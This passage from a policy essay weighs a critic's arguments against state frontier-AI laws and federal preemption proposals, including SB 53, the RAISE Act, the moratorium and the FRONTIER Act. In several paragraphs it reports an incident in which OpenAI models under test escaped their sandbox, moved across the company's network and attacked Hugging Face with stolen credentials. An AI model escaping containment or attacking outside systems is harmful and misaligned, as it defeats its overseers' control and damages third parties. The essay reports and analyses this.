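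According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this incident, because nobody had died or been injured and the law excludes safety tests of this kind. One could argue that a model attacking another company is no longer part of a safety test, but the state would still have to show that the model had used deception and significantly increased a catastrophic risk.

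The June version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered the incident if it had been in force. It required a report once there was "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm, as Lapowsky explains, whereas Hochul's proposal required one only after harm had occurred. Making the bill more like SB 53 gave companies more uniform rules, but it removed a provision that could have covered incidents like this one, which happened about seven months later.

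State officials turned to other laws. In August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and sued OpenAI on November 16. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about safety, according to the Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). It is unclear whether the suit also relies on SB 53.

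This partly supports Chilson, because attorneys general found generally applicable laws they could use against an AI developer, and those in Iowa and Alabama did not need a frontier AI law to begin. California's suit also resembles his scenario about the faulty update, in that a prosecutor is using broad legal language against a famous company after an accident. But that language comes from the kind of law Chilson prefers. Public nuisance is at least as vague as reasonable care, and a company under pressure to settle has the same incentives under either. If his argument about ambitious prosecutors is right, it also counts against relying on general laws.

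The incident is also awkward for supporters of SB 53, because the law's central reporting duty did not apply to one of the first known cases of an AI system autonomously attacking another company. Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished.

### Whether the danger is hypothetical

Chilson wrote in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* that there was "exactly zero evidence" of a special risk above SB 1047's computing threshold that tort and consumer protection law did not already sufficiently constrain. This claim is about both models and law, so evidence that models had become dangerous would not refute it by itself. He could reply that existing law was adequate.

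Others shared his skepticism in 2024. Democrats on the House Science Committee told Wiener there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and they wanted more attention to problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. No model had yet crossed the threshold, so there could be no direct evidence about such models. Supporters of the bill saw this lack of evidence as a reason to require tests.

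After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the group's 2025 conclusion that evidence had grown both for models helping novices with weapons and for concerns about loss of control.

Chilson set out his views on catastrophe most fully in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review that the magazine Reason published in January 2026. The book he reviewed was "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that governments must stop its development. Chilson objects to their definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. He thinks these are separate abilities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey without driving the car. If intelligence includes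 steering by definition, Yudkowsky and Soares have assumed part of what they need to prove.

He then applies the distinction to language models, which he says predict text but "have no ability to act in the world". Companies do build agents from them, but he thinks the parts that set goals and make plans use traditional, understandable techniques. His last main argument is that even a superintelligent AI would have to deal with complex systems such as markets, societies and ecosystems, which react to what it does and which nobody can predict reliably, however fast they think.

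The point about definitions is a fair criticism of one step in the book's argument, but it does not show that AI systems will lack goals. Whether they pursue goals is an empirical question, and Chilson's description of them was already out of date. In modern agents, the language model does most of the planning, and ordinary software gives it tools and carries out its commands. Developers also train models to complete tasks, not just to predict text. The models that attacked Hugging Face chose a target and worked out how to reach it, although nobody had asked them to leave the test environment.

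The argument about complex systems holds up better. Hugging Face noticed the attack and shut it down before OpenAI had traced it to its own test. This is an example of the resistance Chilson had in mind, though one contained attack cannot show that defenders will always succeed. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that current companies can build superintelligence, accepts in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the attempt can do damage.

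In the same attack, according to KQED, the models moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they found one with internet access, used stolen credentials against Hugging Face and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. OpenAI had switched off their safety filters, so an ordinary customer might not get the same result from a released model. Still, the attack is strong evidence of a capability that could contribute to critical harm, especially if someone stole a model or removed its safeguards.

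The danger is no longer purely hypothetical, at least for cyberattacks. The evidence does not show that AI is likely to kill everyone, and no known incident has come near the casualty thresholds in these laws. Chilson's claim about existing law is harder to judge. Courts may yet make OpenAI pay for the July attack, but the prospect of liability did not prevent it.

Chilson does not appear to have publicly revised his position in response to these events. In his review, he acknowledged that AI poses "real risks" that deserve "thoughtful governance", including cybersecurity and misuse, but he did not say what that governance should include.

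Salib, a law professor, replies to critics who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and say they want targeted laws, but oppose each one a legislature considers. He names Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, but not Chilson. He argues that their objections mostly apply to any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every enforcer has limited resources. He concludes that a critic should be able to describe a better bill and give some reason to expect it. He also predicted that states would copy a good law rather than write incompatible ones, and New York has since copied much of California's law.

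Chilson doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, so the accusation of inconsistency does not really fit him, but the point about general objections does. Prosecutors can stretch almost any broad statute, including the consumer protection laws he prefers, so he needs to explain why the risk of abuse is a reason to reject a frontier AI law when he accepts that risk elsewhere. His best answer is that fraud and injury are common and well understood, while AI catastrophes are neither. That answer depends on the danger staying remote, and the events of 2026 have made it less convincing.

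## Federal preemption: what the texts, studies and testimony show

If Congress overrode state AI laws, Chilson would no longer need to win the argument over each state bill. Congress came closest to doing so in May 2025, when the House passed the moratorium as part of President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

### The moratorium's text and defeat

Under the House text, no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide that leans in the proposal's favor, quotes the text's definitions. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produced a simple output, such as a score, "to materially influence or replace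 human decision making". That definition would cover a lot of ordinary software for scoring loan and job applicants.

The guide lists four kinds of law that states could still enforce:

- laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI;
- laws that mainly streamlined licensing, permitting or zoning in a way that helped people adopt AI;
- laws that put no substantive requirements on AI, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or it applied equally to non-AI systems doing comparable work;
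- laws whose fees or bonds were reasonable, reflected costs and treated AI like comparable systems.

An ordinary fraud statute would survive, but laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not.

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with the budget, so the Senate version required states to accept the moratorium to get new federal broadband funds. According to Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), supporters also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and added an exception for "generally applicable" laws. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

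That margin probably exaggerates the opposition. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the moratorium failed because of the form the budget rules forced on it, and that many senators would still support a ban on state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, promised to bring it back.

### Chilson's reply to the opponents

On May 19, three days before the House vote, more than 100 organizations signed a letter asking House members to reject the moratorium (Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). Chilson replied the next day in a social media thread, arguing that generally applicable laws would remain in force, that people could still sue AI companies, and that the signatories had misused a medical study. He also says the Abundance Institute led a letter supporting the moratorium.

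Chilson was mostly right about generally applicable laws. The signatories called the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and wrote that even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be unaccountable. This was a large exaggeration, which they partly conceded by worrying about how states would enforce "laws of general applicability".

But when Chilson wrote his thread, the text protected general laws only indirectly, through the exception for requirements that also applied to non-AI systems. Frazier and Thierer thought it unclear whether the ban would reach general laws that happened to affect AI, though they expected courts to read it narrowly. They advised a state worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen its rules for all automated decision systems, but those systems were one of the three things the moratorium named. A cautious legislature would therefore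 have had to write a rule that covered human loan officers too.

He was also right that lawsuits would continue. Someone injured by an AI product could still have sued for negligence, though a state could not have created a special liability rule for AI. The signatories argued more persuasively that without disclosure rules for AI, state officials would often learn too little about a system to enforce the general laws. For example, a job applicant who doesn't get an interview may never find out that software scored the application.

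Some of the laws at risk had little to do with frontier AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history for the Carnegie Endowment, report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Legislators in 22 states banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. The moratorium could have blocked such a law unless the law treated images made by other means the same way.

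The dispute over the medical study is about a claim that AI programs were making healthcare decisions "that have led to adverse and biased outcomes". The signatories cited a December 20, 2023, Axios article about AI bias in diagnosis. The study is almost certainly a randomized study on that subject by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which the medical journal JAMA had published a day earlier.

Jabbour and colleagues had 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimate how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the model also showed them what it had based its answer on. The researchers also built deliberately biased models,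 including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly help.

The signatories described this study badly. The clinicians made the decisions, no real patient was affected, and the researchers had introduced the biases themselves. But the study also suggests that a doctor who checks an AI system's advice will often fail to notice that the system is biased. It doesn't show how common such biases are in hospitals, or whether malpractice law already deals with them. Chilson was right about the error, but the study was only one of several examples in the letter. Others, such as a lawsuit over a chatbot's conversations with children, involved real people.

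### What would replace the state rules

In May 2025, a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general made a more serious objection, that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them. Chilson can answer this by defending general laws only if those laws are enough, and he and supporters of SB 1047 disagree about the same point.

Frazier and Thierer replied that Congress had done this before. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while the federal government was also withdrawing from those areas, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred certain taxes on internet access and online commerce without creating new ones. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that both were reasonable laws but points out that they were narrow. After 1978 states could still decide how much an airline owed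 for damaged luggage and where a city could build near its airport. A comparable AI law would have barred a few well-understood kinds of regulation, while the moratorium covered nearly every rule aimed at AI.

He compares it to deciding, a few years after the first homes had electric light, which level of government should license electricians and bury power lines. Nobody could have known enough to do that well. His argument also counts against ambitious state laws, since a state can guess wrong, and he concedes that early regulation can lock in bad rules. But a state can correct its own mistake without waiting for Congress.

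There may also be a constitutional problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private parties there. Congress could try to meet this requirement by giving AI companies a right to operate free of certain state rules, similar to the right the Court has found in the airline law.

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempted state rules on earlier technologies, it usually acted after conflicting laws had begun to appear, and it usually supplied a federal rule. Carmakers, for example, opposed California's limits on exhaust fumes in the early 1960s but did not ask for a national standard until New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own. Congress then overrode the other states and let California seek a waiver, which left carmakers with two standards, a number they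 could accept, instead of many.

Congress can also act quickly against a single state's law. In 2016 it overrode Vermont's labeling rule for genetically modified food less than a month after the rule took effect. But few scientists defended that rule, and about half the states were considering something similar. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins saw no AI law in a comparable position. Only Colorado had passed a broad AI law, and the state was already reconsidering it.

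The number of state AI bills makes the patchwork of state laws look worse than it is. According to Citizens Against Government Waste's *Artificial Intelligence The Smart Way Is Stay Out of the Way* (2026), which opposes most AI regulation, state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and 38 states adopted about 100 measures. Few of the bills that pass affect how developers train models, and New York's frontier AI law largely matches California's.

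The Carnegie analysis nevertheless supports Chilson more on frontier models than on any other subject. Fu and Phillips-Robins think model development is the strongest candidate for federal rules, because the market is national and the federal government has national security expertise that states lack. They suggest starting with transparency and incident reporting. Chilson could accept much of their reasoning about who should regulate frontier models and still disagree about whether anyone should regulate them before harm occurs.

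### From a ten-year ban to a "time-limited" one

In November 2025 Republicans tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump then issued an executive order on December 11 that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in a Washington Legal Foundation blog post (2026). The post concludes that preemption will still need a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

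On January 28, 2026, Chilson and more than 40 others sent Congress an Americans for Prosperity letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Americans for Prosperity is a political group in the Koch network, and the other signatories included the trade groups NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. Unlike the New York letter, this one was written "on behalf of our respective organizations", so it states the Abundance Institute's position as well as Chilson's.

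The signatories asked Congress for "time-limited" preemption of "certain" state laws while it worked out a national framework. They did not say how many years they wanted or which laws they meant. The moratorium also had a time limit, and its supporters were already calling it a temporary pause in June 2025. The clearer change is that the signatories now presented preemption as a step toward federal rules, which partly meets the attorneys general's objection.

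It does so only in part, because the state laws would stop first and Congress would write the framework later. If Congress then failed to agree, the effect would be the same as the moratorium's, at least until the time ran out. Bullock found in his history of earlier technologies that preemption came after Washington had decided how to regulate. The signatories also predicted higher prices and fewer startups under a patchwork of state laws, but gave no figures.

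Chilson signed for the institute again in March, after the White House had published a legislative framework. The letter of March 24, which the conservative group Independent Women (2026) published, urged Congress to adopt the framework and called for a consistent national standard "for AI development". The signatories accepted that states should enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. They no longer mentioned a time limit. They also did not name any duty that the national standard should put on developers, so it is unclear whether they wanted federal safety rules or only an end to state ones.

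### His testimony in Congress

Chilson's testimony to Congress adds little to this argument. On April 1, 2025, he testified to a House Oversight subcommittee at a hearing about AI, data centers and electricity. Citizens Against Government Waste quotes him on the "important challenges" facing AI companies and the energy providers they rely on. This testimony is relevant to how states handle power plants and permits, but hardly to frontier AI laws.

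According to POPVOX, a site that tracks Congress, he has also appeared before the House Judiciary subcommittee that covers regulatory reform and antitrust, but the site gives no date or subject. In June 2026 he testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee for a hearing on economic competitiveness. The bills discussed dealt with robotics, quantum computing, open-source AI, biotechnology and supply chains, and his written testimony also criticized European regulation of American companies. He cited no state AI law in the endnotes.

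None of these hearings was about SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and there is no sign that he testified on those bills in California or New York. He made his case against them in essays and in letters he signed.

### The Great American AI Act

Bullock had correctly predicted that the next serious attempt at preemption would have to come with federal rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI,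 Trahan came to support a bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

Chilson defended the draft's preemption section in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* (2026), a newsletter post answering an analysis by Bullock. Bullock liked much of the draft but called its preemption "sweeping", while Chilson thought it "extremely narrow". He argued that Bullock kept writing "AI development" where the draft had "AI model development". Section 121 barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", and the draft defined a model as a set of weights. A company that builds a hiring tool or a chatbot on someone else's model is not developing a model under that definition.

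The draft also preserved state laws on anything that happens after a model is deployed. Chilson applied this to Bullock's examples. Colorado's law on automated decisions mostly covers companies that don't train models. Idaho's chatbot law requires warnings, protections for minors and a plan for users who mention suicide, all of which an operator can provide without retraining a model.

This reading is careful, and the missing word does matter. But Chilson also agreed that the section would reach state frontier safety laws and a few others, such as California's rule on documenting training data. The draft counted testing a model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release as "development", so it would have frozen the central duties in laws like SB 53. The section is "narrow", as Chilson put it, in the number of laws it would reach, but those are the laws that matter to people who worry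 about catastrophes.

His reading is also less certain where a state regulates a product but a company can comply only by changing the model. Bullock thought courts might strike down such a law because of its effect. Chilson doubted that it would "specifically" regulate model development, and he thought there were few such laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects that the core safety work takes place during development, so a state that can regulate only deployment cannot reach it. This objection is strong for dangers that come from a model's basic abilities but weaker for chatbot warnings and age checks.

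### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a smaller bill that grew out of the draft. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Unlike the draft, it has no three-year limit. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own agencies.

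Most of SB 53 falls within those areas. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether California could keep enforcing an existing law, but the bill covers enforcement as well as adoption, and its sponsors want a uniform national standard. SB 53's whistleblower protections would be more likely to survive because they are not on the list.

The bill seems less suited to blocking the kind of law Chilson has fought hardest than to blocking requirements for disclosures, audits or incident reports. SB 1047 included a duty to take reasonable care, and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act included a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would stop a state from requiring official approval before release, but its text does not clearly rule out these other duties, though a court might decide that they conflicted with the federal scheme.

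The federal duties would be heavier than California's in several ways. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The largest developers would also face assessments by government-licensed organizations. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which had become public the same week.

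The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to ten years in prison. The bill would thus let a federal official halt models directly, a power the hostile officials in Chilson's SB 1047 scenario lacked.

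The bill would also limit this emergency power in a way Chilson might welcome. In his newsletter he complained that the White House had been blocking new models "opaquely and unpredictably". Under the bill, the president and other federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, which require written reasons and notice to Congress. Chilson's method of legislative red teaming would require weighing that restraint against the new emergency power, and comparing both with what an attorney general can do under SB 53.

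The bill's prospects are poor. It was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), which covered the earlier draft, reported that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.
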